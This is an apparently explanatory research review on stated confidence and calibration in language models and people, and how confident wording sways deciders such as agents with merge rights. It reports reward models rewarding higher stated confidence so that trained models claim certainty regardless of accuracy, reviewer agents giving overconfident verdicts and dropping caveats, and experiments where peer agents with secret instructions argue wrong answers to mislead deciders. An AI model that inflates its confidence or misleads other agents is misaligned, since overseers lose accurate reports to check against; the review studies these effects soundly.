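Wang and colleagues counted how often each model's choice matched the one its stated confidence implied. On HLE at these high penalties, the share ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A high share isn't always a good sign, because a model that reports 100% confidence every time and answers every question is perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.73 on these questions.

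The models' stated confidence was still useful. When the researchers applied the formula to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence to decide for it when to abstain, its average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

If a reviewer behaved like this, it would write "safe" at 67% confidence as readily as at 99%, so the decider could not tell from the verdict alone whether the reviewer was sure. This evidence is limited, because the confidence a model states may differ from its internal probability, and its choices could fit the internal probability better. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.6 Sol later chose almost perfectly in Chu and Huang's scenarios, although the prompt there supplied the probabilities, so Sol did not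 have to judge its own confidence.

### How raters and reward models discourage hedging

Overconfidence seems to develop after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage tends to correct probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, because correcting them improves the predictions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well at this stage, though later training can weaken that match.

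In much of that later training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If raters mark down hedges (phrases such as "possibly" that lower expressed confidence), the reward model learns to do the same, and the language model learns to leave them out.

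In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found evidence of each step in models from 2023. They had an open-source reward model score openings of answers, such as "I think it's", to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with boosters (phrases that express more confidence, such as "I'm certain") scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The GPT and LLaMA-2 models that had gone through preference training used more boosters than hedges, while earlier versions used more hedges than boosters.

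Boosters such as "certainly" were slightly more common in the texts that raters rejected. The raters preferred plain statements, and the reward model also scored these highest. Training on these preferences would therefore be more likely to produce "This change is safe to merge" than "This change is certainly safe to merge". Only about 5% of the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected with an ordinary prompt contained a hedge or a booster. When they asked nine models to express their certainty, boosters became more common than hedges, and 47% of the answers with boosters were wrong. Answers with hedges were wrong 68% of the time, so the wording gave some information about whether an answer was correct.

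The difference in the raters' choices is small, and Zhou and colleagues did not control for the content of the texts. Raters may have rejected some hedged answers because the answers themselves were worse.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to identical answers, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the copy with the higher confidence score higher, even when human raters had rejected the answer. A language model trained against such a reward model can get more reward by claiming more confidence, whether or not its answers improve.

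Their own results complicate the claim that preference training makes calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, ordinary preference training lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, perhaps partly because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed close to 100%. On a set of school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Those figures fit an average stated confidence of about 98% before training and nearly 100% after it, so ECE fell only because the model got more answers right.

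Leng and colleagues also changed the reward so that high confidence raised it only when the answer scored above the recent average, and lowered it when the answer scored below. On everyday-reasoning questions that Llama3-8B answered directly, this change gave an expected calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary preference training, with about the same accuracy. That supports their explanation, since correcting the reward also corrected much of the overconfidence. They tested the change on only two small models.

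### Why guessing pays

Reasoning models also learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and code that has to pass tests. These tasks usually give credit for a right answer and none for anything else. If a right answer earns one point, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes.

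Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests that developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software fix passes the software's tests. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9) and should abstain. Wang and colleagues later put the same rule in their prompts, with little effect on what models did. But they tested models without training for abstention, and Kalai and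 colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring so that developers have a reason to do that training.

The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from grading. It also covers abstaining rather than tone, since a grader that checks only for the right option would give "probably B" the same mark as "certainly B". Right-or-wrong grading therefore better explains why a reviewer gives a verdict when it should say it can't tell than why it uses the word "certainly".

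### How the format of a report removes doubt

A reviewer with well-calibrated internal probabilities can still send a report that leaves them out. Suppose it must report PASS or FAIL, and it writes PASS whenever it considers a change more likely safe than not. It passes 100 changes that it considers 99% likely to be safe and 100 that it considers 60% likely to be safe. The decider sees the same PASS for all 200, so it can't tell the two groups apart. If the reviewer's probabilities are right, about one change in the first group is unsafe, compared with about 40 in the second.

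With the costs used earlier (100 for a bad merge, 5 for a check that catches 90% of flaws), the decider should check only the less certain group. Since it can't tell the groups apart, it should check all 200 changes, which adds 500 in checking costs and prevents about one more bad merge. If it takes PASS to mean certainty and checks nothing, it merges all 41 unsafe changes. The reviewer used no confident words in this example. People in Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on plain statements about as often as on ones with boosters, and a bare PASS is at least as easy to read as certain.

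Short summaries can also make reports sound more certain, because they leave out caveats. Suppose a worker agent writes that all tests pass but that it did not try expired login sessions. The reviewer, limited to 100 words, reports that the tests pass and the login code looks sound. The lead agent then records "login change: safe". No agent has written anything false, but the caveat is gone, so the decider doesn't know to check expired sessions. If a caveat had an 80% chance of surviving each handover, it would have only a 51% chance of surviving three. The 80% is made up for illustration, but the RI-Bench benchmark has measured agents losing witnesses' caveats.

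A numerical confidence field would preserve the difference between 60% and 99%, provided that the reviewer filled it in faithfully.

### Training models to report their confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can largely teach small models to express their uncertainty faithfully. Two of the researchers also worked on the study by Gani and colleagues, in which prompting failed to achieve this.

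In their method, a model answers the same question several times and gives every sentence a confidence score. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how consistently its answers agree, and they reward faithful scores, meaning those that match the estimate. They also reward correct answers, so that the model doesn't become more faithful by becoming less accurate. The method adds to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, by having the model also predict how faithful its own scores are. When an answer's scores are more faithful than average, training reinforces that answer up to twice as strongly if the model's prediction was accurate. "Metacognitive" refers to this self-monitoring. A second model can then turn the scores into suitable hedges.

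Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from a single dataset, PopQA. They tested the models on ten datasets, which included other factual questions, maths problems, questions with no answer and the detection of false statements. A score of 1 means that expressed and internal confidence match perfectly:

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting as hedges |
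|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The improvement carried over to tasks unlike the training questions. On maths problems, Llama went from 0.48 to 0.84 and Qwen from 0.59 to 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much larger but received only special prompts, scored 0.61 and 0.70.

A faithful model can still be wrong most of the time. Llama answered 41% of the questions correctly after this training, up from 31%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its internal confidence and the outcome (lower is better), improved from 0.33 to 0.26, but ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.20. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the added feedback therefore made Llama's wording more faithful but its internal confidence a poorer guide to the truth. The training also measured internal confidence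 by the agreement between repeated answers, and Gani and colleagues found that different measures can give quite different results.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that trains directly for accurate confidence, rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors. After this training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. This is close to what a decider needs, because low confidence would then mark most of the verdicts worth checking. The analysis suggests that the model already had the relevant signal internally and that training mainly improved how it expressed it.

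Calibration may be harder for code. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with three existing methods stated only a few different confidence values on coding problems, and used the same values for right and wrong answers. Two of the three methods explicitly trained models to be calibrated. A code reviewer with this problem would give the same confidence for a sound login change and a dangerous one, and a rule that sent only low-confidence verdicts for checking would let both through.

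## How people weigh confident advice

People who can't judge an adviser's knowledge directly often go by how sure the adviser sounds. Psychologists call this the *confidence heuristic*. It relies on people who sound sure being right more often than people who don't, so it works badly with a source like the reviewer in the merge case, which wrote "certainly" almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

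Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested the heuristic in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to an early press release about the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers assessed 24 stocks and called the same number correctly, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

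Whether this preference is harmful depends on how the client uses the advice. Suppose both advisers recommend the same ten stocks, one giving each a 70% chance of rising and the other 95%, and seven of them rise. A client who only wants a list of stocks loses nothing by hiring the second adviser. A client who decides how much to bet on each stock could lose a lot, because a 95% chance justifies a much bigger bet. An agent with merge rights is more like the second client, since it has to know whether the chance of error is high enough to justify a check.

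The advisers' confidence changed how knowledgeable the students thought they were, so the students weren't just choosing a manner they liked. In the third experiment, it also changed how many correct calls the students believed each adviser had made. Confidence can therefore distort people's view of an adviser's track record, which they should be able to use to judge whether that confidence is justified.

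But people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. Such variation is a reasonable cue, because an adviser who is equally sure of everything, like a reviewer that calls every change "certainly safe", gives no hint of where the mistakes are.

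### Advisers with and without a track record

Much of the research on advice uses the *judge-advisor system*, in which one person, the judge, makes the decision and another, the advisor, only makes a recommendation. In this report's terms, they are the decider and the reporter. In early experiments of this kind, including those of Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), confident advisors had more influence. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that those advisors stated their real confidence, which tended to be higher when they were right, and earned more when the judge answered correctly. Judges therefore had good reason to listen to the confident ones.

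Sah and colleagues invented their advisers so that confidence and accuracy would vary separately. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They then read an adviser's estimate, which named one ten-pound range and a confidence figure, and could revise their own. They knew that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers got all five photographs right, and inaccurate ones missed every time, by two to four ranges. The researchers measured an adviser's influence by how far people moved towards the advice:

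*influence = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|*

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, received advice of 180 and settled on 174 would score 24/30, or 0.8.

In their second study, 131 participants never learned whether their adviser was right. Confident advisers had an average influence of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60. In the example, a participant would settle on about 178 pounds with a confident adviser and 168 with an unconfident one. Accurate and inaccurate advisers had almost the same influence, at 0.77 and 0.79. It was reasonable for participants to move toward a claim of 95% from someone with a better view, and even 30% is well above the 7% chance of picking the right range at random. But they couldn't tell from the messages whether an adviser's figures were reliable.

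People's ratings of an adviser's credibility were a poor guide to how much the adviser influenced them. They rated a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 out of 5 for credibility without feedback and 4.41 after seeing the adviser get everything right, but the adviser's influence was about the same, at 0.89 and 0.84 respectively. Asking a decider how much it trusts a report may therefore reveal little about how it will act on the report.

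Another 126 participants could pay to find out how accurate their adviser was. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought this information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's actual accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. These participants seem to have reasoned like a decider that reads "certainly" in a verdict and accepts it without checking. Confident wording then makes a wrong verdict more persuasive and the error less likely to be discovered.

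However, people had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback on one photograph, and even a perfect estimate earned only two tickets. The feedback also arrived after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Not buying was therefore often sensible, and the evidence of a bias is the difference between the two groups rather than the small number of people who bought feedback.

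Sounding sure no longer gave advisers a significant advantage in influence when feedback was free. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisers then had an influence of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, which means people still moved about halfway towards advisers who kept getting the answer wrong. Advisers who were both confident and wrong received the lowest credibility ratings, 2.23 compared with 2.84 for those who were wrong but unsure.

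Witnesses also lose more credibility from an error if they were confident about it, according to *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain. In half the versions, the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. The sure witness was more credible when there was no error, and the uncertain witness was more credible when there was one. In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. They switched to the uncertain one after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else they did that day.

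MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from later experiments that people assume confidence signals accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match, and then go by that evidence. This fits the results with free feedback, but Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they could compare the forecasts with what the stocks did. Sah and colleagues suspect the results differ because working out calibration from 24 probabilities takes more effort than noticing one blatant mistake in a transcript. The merge case is more like the stock forecasts than the transcript. A reviewer that is right nine times in ten and says "certainly" most of the time makes no single glaring mistake, so someone would have to count its errors to notice that it is overconfident.

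### Two people comparing confidence

People with equal power to decide also use confidence to settle disagreements. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes an experiment in which pairs of people saw two displays of six striped patches on each trial and had to say which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. When the partners disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The joint answers were better than the better partner's own.

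Arithmetic helps to explain when this should work. Call a person's sensitivity *s*, the strength of the signal they perceive divided by the random noise in their perception. Suppose that each partner states a confidence on that same scale and that the pair adds the two together, counting them as opposites when the partners disagree. The signals add up in full, but independent noise grows only by the square root of 2:

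*pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2*

Two equal partners are then 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If one partner is 60% as sensitive as the other, the pair is 1.13 times as sensitive as the better partner. At about 41% the gain disappears, and at 30% the pair does 8% worse than the better partner. The pair gives both partners' confidence the same weight, even though the weaker partner's confidence contains as much noise as the stronger partner's and less signal.

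Real pairs also did better when their abilities were similar, and how they communicated also mattered. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, talking worked best when the weaker partner was more than about 60% as sensitive as the stronger one. When the researchers added different amounts of noise to the two partners' images, pairs gained more from sharing their confidence without words than from talking. The researchers suggest that people in conversation lean towards their own opinion, so unequal pairs may have failed partly because of the discussion, not only because of the confidence they shared.

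A pair can also do worse than one person when both partners are equally able. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites experiments by Koriat in which confidence was misleading, but pairs kept following the more confident partner and were less accurate than individuals. An orchestrator that sides with the more confident of two reviewers when they disagree runs the same risk on the kinds of code where reviewers are most often confident and wrong.

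### Operators of automated systems

Engineers and psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines long before language models existed. They call the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself *automation bias*. For example, a supervisor might merge a change because the reviewer approved it, despite a failing test on the screen. *Complacency* means monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable, often while busy with other work, as when a supervisor stopped opening the test results weeks ago because the reviewer had always been right.

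Researchers call relying on automation inappropriately *misuse* and rejecting its capabilities *disuse*. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

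Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because setting it up takes too long. For reliance to be appropriate, trust has to match the system's overall capability. It also needs *resolution*, meaning that it rises and falls with that capability, and *specificity*, meaning that it attaches to particular functions. Suppose a reviewer agent is right about code style 99% of the time and about security 81% of the time. A supervisor who trusts every verdict at 90% is right on average if the two kinds are equally common, but will check style too much and security too little.

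Operators who know only a system's overall reliability can't easily tell when to follow it. In *Supporting trust calibration*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. They tested a display that showed continual updates of the system's confidence in its ability to do the task. A later slide presentation in the conference archive of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, reports that pilots' trust matched the system's capability better with this display than when they were shown only overall reliability.

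Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that better-placed trust doesn't always produce better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 72 people recruited online predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. For each prediction by a model that was right 84% of the time, some participants saw a note such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes, so these figures were accurate, unlike most of the confident wording described so far.

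People who saw the model's confidence figures relied on it more when it was more confident, even when they had to hand over the decision before seeing its prediction. But the figures alone were not enough to improve the final decisions. Zhang and colleagues had trained the participants to perform about as well as the model, and they suggest that the benefit depends on whether people know something that makes up for the model's errors. If the model is 60% sure of a case, and a person would also get such cases right 60% of the time, replacing the model's judgment with the person's won't improve accuracy. Similarly, a low-confidence verdict on a code change is useful only if the supervisor has a better way of judging the change, such as running it.

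Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with studies in which AI advice improves accuracy. In an earlier experiment on detecting deception, the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Every feature the researchers added to the display made people accept more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong. People's accuracy rose because the model was so much better than they were, even though they got no better at telling which predictions to accept.

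People can also defer too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they got 49.8% right, and after the explanations 48.8%, although the explanations made them more confident. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have done far better to accept every answer. They resisted most when they were sure of themselves, since each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting one by about 42%. (The test statistics imply only about 27 participants.)

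### Hedges and boosters from language models

Language models express confidence in ordinary phrases, and people respond strongly to them. Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. Nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", and 4% relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the differences between similar phrases may be due to chance, but the difference between hedged and confident phrases is far too large for that. Hedges make people check, so training that discourages them removes a warning that people would have heeded.

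The same phrase can have a different effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people for each of three groups, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The researchers also had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice exam questions in each language and counted how many of the answers with boosters were wrong. These are the results for the best of the models, GPT-4o:

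| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on answers with boosters | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with boosters were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| "Overreliance risk" (the two multiplied) | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its answers contained a hedge. Yet the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, apparently because they discounted hedges in the language where hedging is more common. If a reviewer hedges everything, its readers may learn to ignore the hedges in the same way.

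Rathi and colleagues call this behaviour overreliance, but their data only partly support that description. GPT-4o's English answers with boosters were right 89% of the time, and relying on them is reasonable if looking up a capital city takes more effort than avoiding a wrong answer is worth. If the stakes were those of the merge case, an 11% error rate would justify a check. They also calculate their risk figure by multiplying rates from two different sets of questions. This assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, but someone who saw the whole answer might notice the error. The description fits better for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers with boosters were wrong 38% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Japanese.

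People relied on plain answers even more than on answers with boosters such as "certainly", so a developer who deleted those words from every report without replacing them might not reduce reliance.

People judge a model's answers better when the wording expresses doubt where the model is unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence matched the models' accuracy less closely than the internal confidence did, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then chose the type of explanation according to the model's internal confidence. People's confidence improved on both measures for all three models tested, although its calibration error generally stayed higher than the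 model's own. So part of the problem is that the ordinary wording leaves out information the model has about how likely it is to be right.

### From human readers to model deciders

A person supervising coding agents is usually in much the same position as the participants who had no feedback or had to pay for it. A flaw in the login code may surface weeks after the merge, and tracing it to one reviewer's report takes work. So we should expect supervisors to follow confident reports more closely and to open the code less often after reading one. They can still compare reports with their own opinion of changes they know well, but this favors reviewers who agree with them and fails when both miss the same flaws. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an engineer probably knows more about the code than these participants knew about strangers' weights or obscure capitals, and people who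 were sure of their own answers often resisted advice.

A model may not make the correction that discredited the confident witnesses, because that correction depends on memory. A person who has seen one confident claim turn out wrong will read the next one differently, but a model that starts each task afresh has no record of an earlier bad merge unless its developers include one in its context. Within a single task, a model can learn from contradictions, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have done in Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout.

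Reputation also restrains human advisers, who may lose clients or standing if their confident advice turns out to be wrong. A reviewer agent has no career to protect, and the next job may go to a new copy with the same title. A developer can also replace the model behind the "reviewer" title overnight, and the old model's record is then little help in judging the new model's verdicts.

People who act on advice usually face consequences if it is wrong. Sah and colleagues' participants could lose lottery tickets, and an engineer who merges a security hole has to explain it. A model deciding whether to accept advice faces no such consequences, although its training or prompt can penalize mistakes. A penalty in the prompt may not be enough, since even heavy ones barely changed the models' behavior in Wang and colleagues' tests.

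## What confident wording does to a model's decision

People rely on an answer far more often when it opens with "I am certain it's" than with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Such phrases also affect language models, but the direction of the effect varies between experiments. Confident wording sometimes makes a model's answers worse, and insistence can make a model less likely to change its answer. When confident messages do persuade a model, they often also contain longer arguments, claims of expertise or better reasons, any of which could explain their success.

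### Markers at the start of an answer

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) was an early test of confident wording, run on models that developers have since replaced. It added 50 different phrases to trivia questions. For example, "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and the model finished the sentence, with no other agent reporting a verdict. The questions stayed the same, so differences in accuracy came from the phrases.

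GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly on average after phrases that weakened the statement and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. On one set of trivia questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that take the truth of the answer for granted caused much of the drop. After "We realize it's", the model got only 14% of capital cities right, though it got them all right after many other phrases.

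The gap was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after boosters on one of the question sets. The two smallest versions of GPT-3 showed no significant difference. Phrases that attributed the information to a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", raised accuracy in all six models on that set, though only by about two points in GPT-4.

So a booster doesn't simply improve a model's answer. But the models in this test had no verdict to accept or reject, because the phrase came before any answer. An agent deciding whether to merge code is in a different position when it reads "certainly safe to merge", because it receives a verdict along with the booster.

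### One estimate in four wordings

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, came closer to the decider's situation by sending models another participant's estimate and changing the words around it. The eight open-weight models were small, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and most dated from 2024. Each one stated how likely a claim was to be true, for example that bats are blind. Dhayalkar wrote a first answer of 20% into the conversation as if the model had given it, then added a message with the other participant's estimate.

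If that figure was 80%, the neutral message read "My estimate is 80%." The assertive message came from someone "who seemed highly confident" and read "I'm certain about this one. It is 80%." The hedged message came from someone "who seemed quite unsure", who was "just guessing" and offered "maybe around 80%". A fourth, neutral message was slightly longer than the hedged one, to test whether length alone had an effect.

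Dhayalkar measures a message's weight by how much of the gap between its own estimate and the other participant's the listening model closes. Sah and colleagues measured an adviser's influence in the same way, but Dhayalkar also keeps the direction of the change. A model that moves from 20% to 50% after hearing 80% gives the message a weight of 0.5. If it drops to 10% instead, the weight is −0.17, because it has moved away from the other participant's estimate. Across all the wordings, between 5% and 24% of updates had a negative weight, depending on the model.

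Some of this movement was drift rather than a response to the message, since the models also changed their estimates when Dhayalkar only asked them to reconsider. Gemma 2 9B, for example, ended outside the range between its initial estimate and its peer's in 38% of exchanges. The figure fell to 5% when Dhayalkar excluded moves that the model's drift could explain.

Dhayalkar reports that the wording significantly changed the weight for most of the models and that length doesn't account for the change. To see how these differences add up, he used each model's measured reactions to simulate 10,000 agents who exchanged estimates for 30 rounds. The starting beliefs and pairings were identical for every wording. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average final belief was 76% after neutral messages, 73% after the longer neutral ones, 48% after assertive ones and 49% after hedged ones.

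The assertive and hedged messages therefore had almost the same effect. In all five models with at least 4 billion parameters, both led to a lower average than the neutral message. If the models had taken the wording as a sign of how much the speaker knew, we would expect the neutral message to fall between the other two. These models may have been reacting more to the presence of a comment on the speaker's confidence than to its meaning, although an average over true, false and uncertain claims can hide effects that go in opposite directions.

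The simulation also exaggerates the effect on a single decider. Dhayalkar found that effects too small to detect in one exchange could grow large over 30 rounds, but an agent with merge rights may read each review only once. He checked the simulation against real groups of 12 agents, but only with the neutral wording.

### Confidence in group discussions

When agents discuss a question with each other, the more confident ones seem to have more influence. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, analysed such discussions, including some among GPT-5.4 Mini agents, with a model that sociologists developed for human groups. In each round, an agent's belief changes as follows:

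*new belief = s × initial belief + (1 − s) × [r × current belief + (1 − r) × weighted average of peers' beliefs]*

Here *s* is the agent's stubbornness and *r* is how strongly it holds on to its latest belief. If an agent starts out 30% sure that a change is safe, its peers average 90%, *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the agent is 54% sure after one round. The weights in the average determine which peers have the most influence, and Bause and colleagues found that these values differ from question to question. They compare the discussion to a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each question to the component best suited to it.

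An agent's confidence relative to the others was the main factor in whom the group followed. Bause and colleagues calculate confidence from how concentrated the agent's initial belief is. For a yes-or-no question, a belief of 50% scores 0, a belief of 60% scores 0.03 and a belief of 90% scores 0.53, so the score rises much faster near certainty.

One possible rule gives each agent a weight proportional to exp(β × confidence), where β sets how strongly the group favours confident agents. Suppose one reviewer is 90% sure that a change is safe and another is 60% sure that it is unsafe. Equal weights would put the chance that it is safe at 65%. With β set to 5 for illustration, the first reviewer gets 92% of the weight and the estimate rises to 86%. The higher estimate is an improvement only if the first reviewer's confidence is justified.

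Bause and colleagues prove more generally that a group that shifts weight between its agents beats its best single member if two gains together exceed one loss. The group gains because different agents are best on different questions and because averaging varied beliefs cancels some errors. It loses by giving weight to agents who are not the best on the question at hand. Overconfident agents increase that loss, and a group that follows them can do worse than one with fixed weights.

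This evidence is about the agents' confidence rather than their wording. The researchers calculated confidence from beliefs the agents never stated, and they did not assign it at random. An agent with a firm belief may be right more often, argue more clearly or hold its position while others give way. Any of these could make it influential even if it used no boosters, such as "definitely".

Hesitant peers may also make a model less confident in its own answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models' confidence fell almost nine times as much when none of their peers committed to an answer as when six did. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hesitation, because having more committed peers also means more support for some answer.

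### Length, rhetoric and reasons

Reports usually contain an argument as well as a verdict, and the argument can sound expert even without words like "certainly". *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* tests several features of such arguments, mostly on deciders from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each decider read five peers' answers and reasons, then gave the final answer. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, the choice of software tools and social stereotypes.

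Most deciders coped with one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were wrong. The researchers then held the number of wrong peers fixed and changed the model that wrote their arguments. They didn't tell the decider which model it was, so the decider could judge the model's ability only from the text. Arguments by Qwen2.5 14B misled the Qwen deciders more than those by the smaller 7B version, and GPT-4o's arguments were more misleading than GPT-4o mini's. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B's arguments misled Qwen deciders even more than GPT-4o's did. The researchers suggest that deciders may find text more persuasive when it resembles their own.

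Length had a similar effect. With only one wrong peer, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy on most tasks. On the stereotype questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost about 3 to 4 points. The larger 14B version lost about 10 points on questions where the text gave enough information to answer, and almost nothing where the right response was that the text didn't say. But three paragraphs can contain more claims than one sentence, so the decider may have responded to the extra content rather than the length.

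The rhetoric experiment is the closest test of confident wording. Three of the five peers argued for a wrong answer, either in a neutral style or in one that stressed their experience and expertise, their logic, or emotion. Qwen2.5 14B was less accurate in every group of academic subjects when the wrong peers stressed expertise or logic than when they used the neutral style. All three rhetorical styles also lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points, on stereotype questions without enough information, but not on those with enough. Qwen2.5 7B was no less accurate with rhetoric than with the neutral style, and was sometimes slightly more accurate.

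In these tests, a language model wrote each version of the argument from scratch. A peer told to sound logical may have found a better argument, and a peer that stressed its expertise made a claim about itself that was missing from the neutral version. The drop in accuracy therefore shows the effect of a whole style, and confident phrases are only part of that style.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a message's influence comes from its reasons. They took discussions in which a peer disagreed with the decider and showed the decider either the peer's final answer alone or the peer's reasoning without the final answer. They then measured how far each version shifted the decider's odds from its own answer to the peer's, compared with no message.

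With Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's bare answer raised the log odds of the decider choosing that answer by 0.59, and the peer's reasoning raised them by 1.31. If the decider had been evenly split between the two answers, the bare answer alone would have raised its probability of choosing the peer's answer to 64%, and the reasoning alone would have raised it to 79%. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in this model and 60% in Gemma 4 E4B. On questions about values, it accounted for 66% to 70% in all three models tested.

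Batra and colleagues did not vary confidence, and the peers' reasoning would have included whatever boosters and hedges they normally use. Their result still shows how much an experiment on wording can miss or misattribute if the reasons change along with the words. In the merge case, if a reviewer writes "certainly safe" and adds a paragraph about session handling, most of its influence may come from the paragraph.

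### Emphasis compared with citations

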